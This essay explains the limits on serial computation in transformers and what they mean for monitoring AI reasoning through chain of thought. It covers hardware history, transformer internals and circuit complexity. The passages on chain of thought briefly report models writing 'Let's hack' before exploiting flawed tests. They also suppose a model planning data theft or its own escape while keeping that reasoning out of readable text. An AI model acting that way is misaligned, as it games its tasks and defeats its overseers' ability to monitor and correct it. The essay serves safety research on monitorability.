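# Limits on serial computation in AI models, and what they mean for monitoring AI reasoning

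## Serial and parallel computation, and how a language model produces text

Large language models, the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text one small piece at a time. Choosing each piece takes a lot of arithmetic, most of which runs in parallel, meaning that many calculations happen at the same time because none of them needs another's result. In serial computation, each step needs the result of the one before it. A standard language model can perform only a limited number of serial steps between one piece of text and the next.

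People who work on AI safety care about that limit because it affects how much they can learn from a model's written reasoning. A model with a hard problem usually writes out some reasoning before it answers, which a person or another program can read. Nobody can directly read the numbers inside the model, which can run to billions for a single answer. If long reasoning has to pass through text, someone reading it has a fair chance of noticing that an AI system is working towards something harmful, but if that reasoning can stay among the numbers, the text may look innocent and reveal little. Which of these is true depends partly on training and partly on how computation works, and the ideas about computation are older than language models.

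### Work and serial depth

Two numbers describe the size of a computation. Blelloch and Maggs, in *Parallel Algorithms*, define its work as the total number of operations and its depth as the longest chain of dependencies among them. Depth is also called serial depth, span, or critical path length. Work determines how much total processing a computation needs, while serial depth determines how long it takes when processors are plentiful.

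Work and serial depth can differ greatly, as adding up 1,024 numbers shows. A person with a calculator keeps a running total, which takes 1,023 additions, each using the result of the one before. But the order of addition doesn't affect the sum, so 512 adders could each add one pair of numbers in the same round, leaving 512 numbers. The next round leaves 256, the one after it 128, and after ten rounds one number remains. The work is still 1,023 additions (512 + 256 + 128 and so on down to 1), but the serial depth has dropped from 1,023 to 10. When n is a power of two, adding n numbers this way takes n − 1 units of work and has a depth of log₂ n. Doubling the list to 2,048 numbers adds one round.

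Few machines can devote 512 adders to one sum. With 64 adders, the first three rounds take eight, four and two turns, and the whole sum takes 21 turns. Brent's theorem gives the general result that a computation of work W and depth D takes on the order of W/P + D steps on P processors. Adding processors reduces W/P but not D.

A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random, and changing one character of the input produces an output that looks unrelated. Suppose we apply SHA-256, a common hash function, to some text, then apply it again to the output, and so on, 1,024 times in total. The work is 1,024 applications, almost the same as the number of additions in the sum. But the 500th application needs the output of the 499th as its input, and until that output exists, a second processor can only guess at a 256-bit string. The number of rounds is therefore also 1,024.

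Cryptographers rely on this. Boneh, Bonneau and colleagues (2019), in *Verifiable Delay Functions*, consider a public lottery that draws its random numbers from stock prices. A trader could test which small price changes would win and make them at the last second, unless computing the lottery result from the prices takes an hour however many processors the trader owns. A long chain of hashes provides that delay. Cryptographers widely believe that there is no shortcut through such a chain for SHA-256. Blocki, Lee and Zhou (2020), in *On the Security of Proofs of Sequential Work in a Post-Quantum World*, proved this for an idealised hash function, whose outputs are truly random. They showed that an attacker who has one round too few has only a negligible chance of reaching the final value, even with a large batch of quantum queries in every round. A better chip can still shorten the delay somewhat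 by computing each hash faster.

| Computation | Work | Serial depth | Work ÷ depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 1,024 numbers with a running total | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1 |
| Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs | 1,023 | 10 | about 102 |
| Scrambling 1,024 times in a row | 1,024 | 1,024 | 1 |

The last column is roughly the number of processors that a computation can keep busy. The running total and the scrambling chain look misleadingly alike there, because the sum also has a shallow method, which someone used to running totals might never think of, while no one knows of a shallow method for the chain. We therefore can't learn much about a problem from the serial depth of one method. Showing that a problem is deep requires ruling out every shallower method of reasonable size.

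Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) use Sudoku to illustrate the difference between serial and parallel computation in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. In an easy puzzle, a solver can fill many blanks independently, while in a hard one each blank depends on others. A stack of easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but adding processors speeds up only the stack. They also caution that a problem can be serial in general even when a parallel method handles most cases that come up in practice.

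### Amdahl's law

Most real jobs mix serial and parallel parts. If a fraction S of a job is serial and the rest splits perfectly among P processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (S + (1 − S)/P).

This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a job takes one processor 100 minutes, 5 of which are serial, then with 100 processors the other 95 minutes shrink to just under one. The job now takes 5.95 minutes, a speedup of 16.8. With 1,000 processors the speedup is 19.6, and Saylor Academy's *Limits and Costs of Parallel Programming* lists 19.99 for 100,000. The speedup can't exceed 20, because the serial part still takes five minutes.

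Amdahl (1967) made the argument without equations. About 40% of the instructions that computers of the time executed were data-management housekeeping, which looked serial to him. He thought a special-purpose machine might cut this housekeeping by a factor of two but was unlikely to cut it by a factor of three, so parallel hardware could raise throughput five to seven times at most. He wanted designers to keep making single processors faster. They did so until the mid-2000s, when progress stalled, according to Hill and Marty (2017) in *Retrospective on Amdahl's Law in the Multicore Era*.

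The law assumes a job of fixed size. If the job grows and its parallel part grows faster than its serial part, extra processors stay useful. The University of Washington course notes *Parallel Algorithm Analysis* give machine learning as an example, because practitioners used additional processors to run more complex neural networks. A language model is a network of this sort, and it is much wider than it is deep.

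### How a transformer produces two tokens

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer reads and writes tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Suppose that one with 60 layers receives the prompt "The Danube flows into the", and that each of the five words is one token. (A rare word might take two or three.)

The model first looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that it stores for every token in its vocabulary. The five embeddings enter the first layer together. A layer is a block of arithmetic that takes in one list of numbers per token and outputs an updated list of the same length for each token. Layer 2 works on the output of layer 1, and so on up to layer 60. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations.

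Within a layer, tokens exchange information through attention. From each token's activations the layer computes three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies the query of the final "the" against the key of every token so far, which gives one score per token. It turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and then averages the values using those weights. In symbols this is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V,

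where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of a key, and softmax is the operation that turns scores into weights. If the key for "Danube" fits the query well, most of what arrives at the final "the" comes from the value for "Danube". Attention reaches only backwards, so "Danube" can draw on "The" but never on "flows". A real layer runs many such comparisons at once, and then passes each token's list separately through a small network of its own.

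A layer processes all five tokens at the same time, but the layers run one after another because each uses the output of the one below. A prompt of 5,000 tokens would therefore pass through the same 60 layers as a prompt of five, with far more computation at each layer.

After the last layer, the model converts the activations of the last token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. "Black" might get 96%, with the remaining 4% spread over thousands of other tokens. A sampling step then draws one token according to these probabilities, in this case "Black". A forward pass is one such run, from the embeddings through all the layers to a next token.

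To produce the second token, the software feeds "Black" back in as the sixth token of the input. The model does not recompute the keys and values of the first five tokens, because they have not changed and are stored for each layer in the KV cache. This cache is large. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives its size as 500 kilobytes per token for Llama-3.1-405B, a model from Meta. The model now has to process only "Black". At each layer, it computes a query, a key and a value for "Black", compares the query with the five cached keys and the new one, and adds the new key and value to the cache for later tokens. After layer 60, the sampling step draws "Sea".

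The cache saves work, but every new token still passes through every layer, as *Decode-Branch Transformers* (2026) notes. The passes also cannot overlap, because the pass that yields "Sea" needs "Black" as its input, just as each scrambling needs the output of the last. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) gives this dependency as the reason processors cannot produce the tokens of one answer in parallel. This model can therefore read 1,000 tokens in 60 sequential layer steps, but it needs 60,000 to write 1,000 tokens.

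The cache lets a model continue a computation from one pass to the next without writing anything down, but only to a small extent. Suppose an intermediate result first appears in the output of layer 50 while the model processes "the". In the next pass, layer 51 can look that result up in the cache, and ten layers remain in which to use it. Layers 1 to 50 have no access to it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) traces these paths through the transformer and concludes that information can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only through the text. The text can carry little information per pass, since one token from a vocabulary of 130,000 holds at most about 17 bits, compared with half a megabyte in the cache.

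However long the input, a chain of steps that never goes through a sampled token can pass through the 60 layers only once. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calls the length of the longest such unreadable chain opaque serial depth, and counts many steps within each layer. For example, attention over 1,024 tokens has to add up 1,024 terms, which takes ten rounds, like the sum above.

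### Chain of thought, and what a monitor reads

A chain of thought is the text a model writes for itself while working towards an answer. Asked for 4,817 × 263, a model might write that 4,817 × 3 is 14,451, that 4,817 × 60 is 289,020 and that 4,817 × 200 is 963,400, and then add the three to get 1,266,871. Once a partial product is in the text, it enters later passes at layer 1 like any other token, so all 60 layers can process it. For this reason, Korbak and colleagues describe the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

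Users first got such text by asking for it in the prompt. Developers now train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer or act. In its basic form, this training rewards a good final result and does not grade the reasoning. The chain of thought can therefore contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their reasoning before exploiting a flaw in a test.

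A monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads the chain of thought along with other information, such as the request and the actions that follow, and flags anything that looks suspicious. The developer can then block the response, substitute a safer action or have someone look more closely. Such a monitor does not read activations or the KV cache. In the Danube example, it would see the seven words but not the computation in the two passes through 60 layers that produced the last two words.

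The worrying case is a model that uses thousands of dependent steps to plan a theft of data or its own escape from a company's computers. Korbak and colleagues argue that in a transformer any sufficiently long chain of such steps must pass through the text at some point. The wiring of the 60-layer model supports this, because it limits how many dependent steps the model can do per token. But we can't tell from the wiring how long a plan must be before the model can no longer compute it between two tokens, and some plans may be computable in fewer dependent steps, as the sum of 1,024 numbers was. Even the steps that pass through the text might be written in a form that no reader would understand.

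## How processors and language models became parallel

A transformer does a huge amount of arithmetic in each layer and has few layers, which suits chips that carry out many calculations at once. Until about 2004, most programmers had little use for such chips, because their existing programs ran much faster on each new processor. *The Future of Computing Performance* (US National Research Council, 2011) puts the improvement at more than 50% a year. The improvement then slowed sharply. Another twenty years at the earlier rate would have made a single chain of dependent steps run over 3,000 times faster. Most of the extra computing power since then has instead come from doing more calculations at once.

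### Dennard scaling and why it failed

For decades engineers made processors faster by shrinking transistors, the tiny switches inside them. In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor κ and lower its voltage by the same factor. The smaller transistor switches κ times as fast, and κ² times as many fit into the same area. The energy per switch falls by κ³, because it depends on the capacitance (how much charge the wiring holds per volt), which falls by κ, and on the square of the voltage, which falls by κ². The heat from each square millimetre therefore stays the same:

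κ² (transistors) × κ (switches per second) × 1/κ³ (energy per switch) = 1.

This is Dennard scaling. From one generation of chips to the next κ was typically 1.4, so engineers could have twice as many transistors and a clock about 40% faster for the same power. (The clock sets the pace at which a processor takes its steps. At 3 GHz it ticks three billion times a second.)

The scheme requires ever lower voltages, but leakage limits how far they can fall. A transistor that is off blocks current with an energy barrier, and the height of that barrier is called the threshold voltage. Some current always leaks through because heat gives some electrons enough energy to cross the barrier, and lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases the leakage about tenfold. Thresholds were once around 800 millivolts, so engineers could lower them for years before leakage mattered. According to the National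 Research Council, leakage had begun to affect the power consumption of the whole chip by the generation with 90-nanometre features, and the voltages nearly stopped falling. With the voltage fixed, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of κ, and the product above becomes κ², or about 2, so a new chip of the same size, run at its full speed, would give off about twice as much heat as the old one.

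Designers had little room left for extra heat. They had raised clock speeds well beyond what faster transistors alone allowed by splitting the handling of each instruction into more, shorter stages. Intel's 386, from 1985, had two stages, and the late Pentium 4 had more than 30. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a database of 790 processors, estimate that without such changes the processors of 2012 would have run at only about 500 MHz. They also found that heat per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between the 386 and 2005. The fastest processors had reached the limit of air cooling, about 130 watts per chip.

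In 2004 Intel cancelled two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) links the cancellation to this heat problem, which in practice limited clock speeds to around 4 GHz. Intel and its competitors turned to chips with several cores, each a complete processor that used less power.

### Clock speed, cores and single-thread speed

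A thread is a sequence of instructions that a core carries out in order, so single-thread speed is the closest benchmark measure of serial speed. The most widely used benchmarks come from SPEC, an industry body. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) averaged the specifications of machines that companies had submitted to four successive versions of SPEC's tests. The average clock speed rose from 319 MHz in the 1995 version to 2,220 MHz in the 2000 version, but had reached only 2,571 MHz by the 2017 version. By then, the average number of cores had risen from 2.4 to 16.5.

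Karl Rupp's processor dataset on GitHub includes two Intel server chips, the Xeon X5690 from 2011 and the Xeon Platinum 8380 from 2021. The X5690 ran at 3.47 GHz, handled 12 threads at once and scored 46.7 on SPEC's integer speed test. The 8380 ran at 2.3 GHz and handled 80 threads, and its score, converted to the same scale, was 105.3. The score rose 2.3-fold over the decade, whereas growth of 50% a year would have raised it 58-fold.

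Even 2.3-fold probably overstates the newer chip's gain in serial speed. In *42 Years of Microprocessor Trend Data*, Rupp attributes the recent gains on this test mainly to compilers, the programs that translate code for the processor, which had become able to split supposedly serial code into parallel pieces. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) tried to correct for this by dropping the six tests that seemed to benefit most. Using a trend line drawn by eye, it estimated a 28-fold gain between 1996 and 2004 and a 4.6-fold gain over the next eight years.

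Clock speed now has little effect on performance within the range on sale. Shape of Code's *CPU frequency not relevant to SPEC benchmark performance* (2025) fits a formula to 9,161 benchmark results from 2017 to 2024. According to the formula, raising clock speed from 1.7 to 4.7 GHz, the slowest to the fastest, adds about 22% to the score. Going from the lowest to the highest memory bandwidth, the rate at which data reaches the processor, doubles the score.

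By contrast, *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Agostini and colleagues, 2019) concludes from more than 4,000 chips released since 2000 that Dennard scaling broadly held until the newest ones. But its detailed power figures come from graphics chips, whose clocks started at around 600 MHz and still had room to triple. We would also expect steady heat per square millimetre if cooling limits forced designers to hold it constant. The finding therefore doesn't conflict much with the stall in single-thread speed, which appears in every dataset above.

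### What a graphics processor does differently

Engineers design an ordinary processor, or CPU, to finish one thread as soon as possible. A thread often has to wait for data from memory or for a result that determines which instruction comes next. Engineers therefore devote much of the chip to caches, which keep recently used data nearby, and to circuits that predict the next instruction and start on it early.

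A graphics processing unit, or GPU, began as a chip for drawing 3D scenes. It has about 33 milliseconds to draw the millions of pixels in a scene, and it can compute most of them independently. It doesn't matter how long any one pixel takes if the whole picture is ready in time. So designers leave out most of the guessing hardware and much of the cache, and fill the space with arithmetic units. On Nvidia's chips, 32 threads share each instruction, so the chip needs fewer control circuits, and when one group of threads has to wait for memory, the chip switches to another. According to Nvidia's *Introduction* to GPU programming, a CPU runs a few tens of threads at a time, while a GPU runs thousands, each more slowly.

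Sun and colleagues found that in 2019 a typical CPU could do about a tenth as much arithmetic per second as a GPU. The best server CPUs had come much closer, partly by adding more cores and wider instructions, which made them more like GPUs.

Neural networks are very well suited to GPUs. If a layer produces 4,096 numbers for each of 1,000 tokens, it has about four million outputs. In the matrix multiplications that make up most of the work, none of these outputs depends on another, so a GPU can compute them in parallel, much as it does pixels.

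### From recurrent networks to transformers

The leading language models of the mid-2010s could not take full advantage of this. They were recurrent neural networks, which read text one token at a time and keep a hidden state, a list of numbers that stores what the network has retained so far. The state after token t is a function of that token and the state after token t − 1. To read "The Danube flows into the", the network has to finish processing "Danube" before it can start on "flows", much as each hash in a chain can be computed only after the one before it. *Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022) gives this as the reason recurrent networks are slow to train and use.

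Developers could keep a GPU busier by feeding it many texts at once. But Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Attention Is All You Need* that the longer the texts, the fewer fit into memory. Their paper introduced the transformer, which replaces recurrence with attention. They compared types of layer as follows, where n is the number of tokens, d is the length of the list of numbers for each token, and k is the number of neighbouring tokens that a convolutional layer combines.

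| Layer type | Work per layer | Sequential operations | Longest path between two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | O(n² · d) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Recurrent | O(n · d²) | O(n) | O(n) |
| Convolutional | O(k · n · d²) | O(1) | O(logₖ n) |

O(n) means that a quantity grows in proportion to n, and O(1) means that it stays the same however long the text is. The O(1) figure for self-attention is correct only if a large matrix multiplication counts as one operation, leaving out the roughly log₂ n rounds of addition inside it.

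Self-attention can require more total work than a recurrent layer, even when it is faster. With d = 512, the width of the basic model in the paper, these formulas give self-attention about a tenth of the work of a recurrent layer for a sentence of 50 tokens, and about ten times as much for a document of 5,000 tokens. On a chip with thousands of arithmetic units, self-attention may still be faster for the long document, because the recurrent layer has to take its 5,000 steps in order.

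Training can use this parallelism in full because the text already exists. The model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, even where it would have written something else. Given "The Danube flows into the Black Sea", a single forward pass predicts the token after "The", the token after "Danube", and so on for every position at once. Attention doesn't reach later tokens, so the model can't use "Black" to predict "Black".

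A 60-layer transformer therefore needs only 60 sequential layer steps to process 1,000 tokens of training text, as it does for a prompt. A 60-layer recurrent network needs 1,059, because its longest chain runs along the whole text and up through the layers. Training also includes a backward pass to adjust the network, which roughly doubles both counts. The transformer loses this advantage when generating text, because both networks have to produce each token before starting on the next.

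The switch from recurrent networks to transformers also limited how long a computation can run without being written out. A recurrent network's hidden state passes from token to token without going through text, so a chain of steps that nobody can read can grow as long as the document. In a transformer, such a chain ends at the top layer. Some newer designs bring recurrence back, for reasons that have little to do with monitoring.

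### Why models grew wider faster than they grew deeper

When training processes a whole text in parallel, most of the steps that must still run in order within a forward pass come from the layers. An extra layer adds a step to every token the model writes, and a second chip can't run that step in advance. A wider layer adds work that more chips can share, but the chips still have to exchange results before the next layer begins. In the Semiconductor Engineering article *Amdahl Limits On AI*, Pierre-Xavier Thomas of the chip-design company Cadence said this synchronisation would remain even if the layers took no time.

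Developers have also built mixture-of-experts models, in which a layer contains many small networks side by side and a router sends each token through only a few of them. This lets the model store far more without taking more steps per token. Developers can also easily train on more data, at least up to a point, because GPUs can process many texts at once.

Very deep networks are also harder to train. Training sends an error signal backwards through every layer to work out how each should change. If each layer weakened the signal by 5%, less than 5% of it would be left after 60 layers and almost none after 600. Vaswani and colleagues used a standard remedy, the residual connection, which adds each sublayer's input back to its output and gives the signal a more direct route. This helps a great deal, but developers still can't stack layers without limit.

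Early measurements suggested that developers lost little by keeping models shallow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models of many shapes and found that the total number of parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) mattered far more than their arrangement. One model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss (the prediction error) of a similarly sized 48-layer model with the shape OpenAI had used for GPT-2. The 6-layer model took an eighth as many layer steps per token. However, the loss is an average over ordinary text, in which most tokens probably don't need a long chain of reasoning, so a 3% difference could hide a larger one on problems that do.

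*The Depth-to-Width Interplay in Self-Attention* (2020) qualified this result. Its theory predicts that extra depth helps only some networks, depending on the balance between depth and width, and it recommends increasing the two together. In *The Depth Delusion*, Fahim and Karim (2026) trained 30 transformers of up to 7 billion parameters and estimated that the best depth grows as computing power raised to the exponent 0.12, and the best width as computing power raised to 0.34. Under this rule, the best model for a thousand times more computing power would be about ten times wider and a little over twice as deep. They also found that too many layers can do harm. Their 64-layer model had a higher loss than a 32-layer model with slightly more parameters. Seven billion parameters is small by current standards, and the rule may not hold for models a hundred times larger.

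Published layer counts fit the general pattern.

| Model | Year | Layers | Width | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | 48 | 1,600 | 1.5 billion |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2020 | 96 | 12,288 | 175 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 2024 | 126 | 16,384 | 405 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 2024 | 61 | 7,168 | 671 billion |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | 2025 | 61 | 7,168 | 1 trillion |

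Between GPT-2 and Kimi K2, the number of parameters grew more than 600-fold, while the number of layers grew by about a quarter. Most of Kimi K2's parameters are in its experts. Each layer has 384 experts, and each token passes through only a handful of them. Developers of the leading closed models rarely publish such figures, so outsiders can only guess how many layers those models have.

### Did the hardware choose the transformer?

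If transformers became dominant because they happened to suit the available chips, different chips might one day favour models that reason at length without writing out their reasoning. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) makes the best-known argument for the influence of hardware. She uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea succeeds because it suits the existing hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

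Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s, but the CPUs of the time were poor at large matrix multiplications, and the field took three decades to accept the approach. Then researchers found that GPUs, chips made for video games, handled these multiplications well. In 2012 Google used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. Hooker also describes capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that ran reasonably well on CPUs and very badly on GPUs. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about transformers. As companies tune chips to them, rivals such as text diffusion, which refines a whole passage over several rounds, may never be tested fairly.

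The transformer also had advantages that don't depend on speed or hardware. Vaswani and colleagues argued that a network learns the relation between two distant words more easily when the path between them is short. In a recurrent network, the error signal has to pass through every token between them and weakens along the way. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) makes the same point.

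The results in the 2017 paper help separate the two explanations. Convolutional networks, like transformers, process all positions at once, so they also suit GPUs. On English-to-German translation, a convolutional system called ConvS2S scored 25.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. The smaller of the two transformers scored 27.3 with about a third of the training computation. Suitability for parallel chips can't easily explain that gap. A poor fit with those chips may well explain why recurrent networks fell behind, since it made training them on comparable amounts of text impractical, but this isn't certain. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

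So hardware probably did much to rule out recurrence, but attention replaced other parallel designs because it performed better. For monitoring, the argument about path length is more reassuring than the one about hardware. If long chains of unwritten steps are hard to train because the error signal has to travel back along them, a faster serial chip wouldn't remove the difficulty.

### Serial training and faster chips

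The writer Gwern, in *Hardware Hedging Scaling Risks*, argues that AI training could become serial. Most of the important problems in scientific computing are highly serial, and deep learning is an exception that may not last. Developers now train a model in hundreds of thousands of large updates, each based on many texts processed together. A better method might use millions or billions of tiny updates, each depending on the last. A new recurrent design that can't be trained in parallel might also turn out to be better.

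Most of a giant GPU data centre would then sit idle during the main training run, and whoever owned the chips that ran a single copy of a model fastest would have the advantage. If such a chip took each step 50 times faster, competitors with GPUs would need 25 years to match a six-month training run. Gwern puts the probability of this scenario at under 25%, which he considers high enough for the largest companies to insure against. Liu and colleagues also think the existence of inherently serial problems has consequences for hardware.

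These possibilities would affect monitoring very differently. A training method with billions of tiny updates changes how a model learns but needn't change its architecture, so the model could still have as few layers between tokens as before. A successful recurrent design could remove that limit on serial computation.

Gwern's candidate for a serial chip comes from Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer and sells fast text generation. A GPU has to fetch a large part of the model from memory to write each token, and memory has improved slowly. Michael Frank of the chip company Arteris IP told Semiconductor Engineering that memory bandwidth had doubled while computing capability grew tenfold or more. A chip that keeps the model beside its arithmetic units avoids much of the time spent fetching it. In one benchmark that Gwern cites, Cerebras ran Meta's Llama-3.1-70B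 at 20 times the speed of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Such a chip runs more steps per second but the same number per token. Suppose a 60-layer model takes a tenth of a millisecond per layer, so it writes a token every 6 milliseconds, or about 167 a second. On a chip 20 times faster, it would write about 3,300 a second. Each token would still take 60 layer steps, and a monitor would have less time to read the same text. A developer could also use the extra speed to build a deeper model. At 167 tokens a second, the faster chip would have time for 1,200 layers per token. Delay would then be a much weaker reason to keep models shallow, though the developer would still have to find a way to train 1,200 layers.

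## What a single forward pass cannot compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single forward pass should fail on long inputs when every way of solving the problem takes a number of dependent steps that grows with the input. Some problems can be solved in either many steps or few. For example, adding 1,024 numbers one at a time takes 1,023 steps, but adding them in pairs takes only 10 rounds. To work out which problems have no short method, researchers use circuit complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how large and how deep a circuit must be to solve a given problem.

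### Problems sorted by depth

A circuit here is a network of simple gates with no loops. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate flips its input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the longest path from an input to an output. Each circuit takes inputs of one fixed length, so theorists study families with one circuit for every length n and ask how fast the depth grows with n. They let the number of gates grow only polynomially, for example as n² or n³. Without that limit, depth would mean very little, because an exponentially large circuit with a depth of three can store the answer to every possible input and look it up.

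*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard complexity classes. They are listed below, and each contains the ones before it.

| Class | What it allows | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC⁰ | Constant depth, with AND and OR gates that take any number of inputs | Checking whether two strings are identical |
| TC⁰ | The same, plus gates that count | Adding up a list of n numbers |
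| NC¹ | Depth proportional to log n, with at most two inputs per gate | Tracking five objects through n shuffles |
| NC | Depth up to some fixed power of log n | Finding out whether a network of one-way streets connects two places |
| P | Any algorithm that takes a polynomial number of steps | Working out the output of a given circuit |

A counting gate outputs 1 if enough of its inputs are 1, for example more than half. With such gates, a circuit can add 1,024 numbers or a million at the same depth, whereas two-input adders need ten rounds to add 1,024.

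The example for P is P-complete, which means that a highly parallel procedure can convert every other problem in P into it. Working out what follows from a list of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is also P-complete. A shallow circuit for either problem would give every polynomial-time algorithm a fast parallel version, which few complexity theorists think possible.

### Five cups and 1,024 shuffles

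Suppose five cups labelled A to E stand in a row, and someone rearranges them 1,024 times. One shuffle might swap the first two cups, and another might move the last cup to the front. A person who watches every shuffle can easily say what order the cups end up in, since there are only 120 possible orders, but updating the order after each shuffle takes 1,024 steps in a row.

A parallel method needs only ten rounds. Any two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, which processors can look up in a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. They can therefore merge the shuffles in pairs, just as they added the 1,024 numbers, so the problem is in NC¹.

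Counting gates don't obviously make it possible to track the cups through a series of shuffles in constant depth. They would if every shuffle rotated the whole row by some number of places, because the final order would depend only on the total rotation, and TC⁰ circuits can add. With arbitrary shuffles, order matters, so no total over the shuffles determines the result. For example, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then positions 2 and 3 moves the first cup to position 3, but doing the same swaps in reverse order moves it to position 2.

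Complexity theorists have shown that the five-cup problem is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If constant-depth circuits with counting gates could solve it, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class, and most theorists believe they differ. With four cups or fewer, the shuffles have enough extra structure that these circuits can solve the problem.

### Why a transformer fits into a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assume that each number inside the model has at most c·log n bits, where n is the number of tokens and c is a constant. That is enough to record a position in the prompt (16 bits can distinguish 65,536 positions) but not to store the whole prompt in one number.

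Their proof replaces the model's arithmetic with lookup tables. There are only n^c different strings of c·log n bits, so a circuit of polynomial size can list the answer for each and find the right one at depth 3. The circuit computes all the attention scores this way at the same time. Next it has to add the scores to normalise them. This is a sum of n terms, which counting gates can do at some constant depth s. It then uses more tables to weight the tokens' activations, adds n terms again, and uses a final set of tables for the small network at the end of the layer. One layer comes to 9 + 2s, and looking up the embeddings adds 3. A transformer with L layers therefore has a circuit of depth

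3 + (9 + 2s) · L.

For 60 layers this is 543 + 120s. The prompt length n doesn't appear in the formula, although the number of gates grows with n.

They also proved that the family of circuits is uniform, meaning that a single program with very little memory can generate the circuit for any input length n. Without this condition, a designer could build the answers to uncomputable questions into the circuits, one length at a time, and comparing them with ordinary algorithms would make no sense.

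If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers gets some series of shuffles wrong once the series is long enough, no matter how wide its layers are or how well it is trained.

Other researchers have varied the assumption about precision. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the bound to far more bits than any real model uses. Li and colleagues fixed the number of bits, as real chips do, and rounded after every addition. A running total can then stop growing. In a common 16-bit format, for instance, 2,048 + 1 rounds to 2,048. Under this assumption the model can solve only problems in AC⁰, so it cannot even take a majority vote over a long list. According to a survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results for transformers without a chain of thought place them inside TC⁰.

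### The parallelism tradeoff

Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this limit comes more from parallelism than from attention. TC⁰ contains, roughly, the problems that a machine with enough processors can solve in constant time, and transformers are highly parallel by design. If so, any equally parallel architecture should have a similar limit. They call this the parallelism tradeoff and present it as speculation. They also mention, without evidence, that the limit might help a model learn by ruling out needlessly complicated solutions.

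If the tradeoff holds, the demand for parallelism that made recurrent networks unpopular also keeps unwritten reasoning shallow. To escape the limit, developers would have to give up some parallelism, so replacing attention with another operation that runs on all tokens at once wouldn't be enough. They might not have to give up much, since merging shuffles in pairs takes only ten rounds for 1,024 shuffles and twenty for a million.

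### What written steps add

The model can instead write down the order of the cups after each shuffle, starting with "BACDE". In the next pass, attention fetches the latest order and the next shuffle, so the layers have to look up only one result. A shallow model can do this for any number of shuffles, as long as it writes one short line for each. Anyone reading the output can then see every intermediate order.

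Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what a given number of written steps makes possible. If CoT(t) is the set of problems a transformer can solve with t written steps, then

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n).

TIME(t) is the set of problems that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a simple computer, can solve in about t steps. SPACE(t + log n) is the set it can solve with about t + log n cells of memory, where n is the length of the input. They also showed that t written steps can't replace much more than t² + n² steps of ordinary computation.

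| Written steps, for an input of n tokens | What the transformer can solve | What it still can't solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ | The five-cup problem, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| About log n | At most the problems solvable with a few pointers' worth of memory (the class L) | One-way street networks, if L is smaller than the class for which that problem is complete |
| Proportional to n | All tracking tasks with a fixed number of states, including the cups | Anything that needs much more than n² time or n memory |
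| Proportional to n² | One-way street networks as well | Anything that needs much more than n⁴ time or n² memory |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Everything outside P |

For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, log₂ n is only ten reasoning steps. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which so few steps help, and Li and colleagues proved that a fixed-precision model with logarithmically many steps stays within AC⁰. Longer chains soon take a lot of computation, since n² steps would mean a million tokens of reasoning for a 1,000-token prompt.

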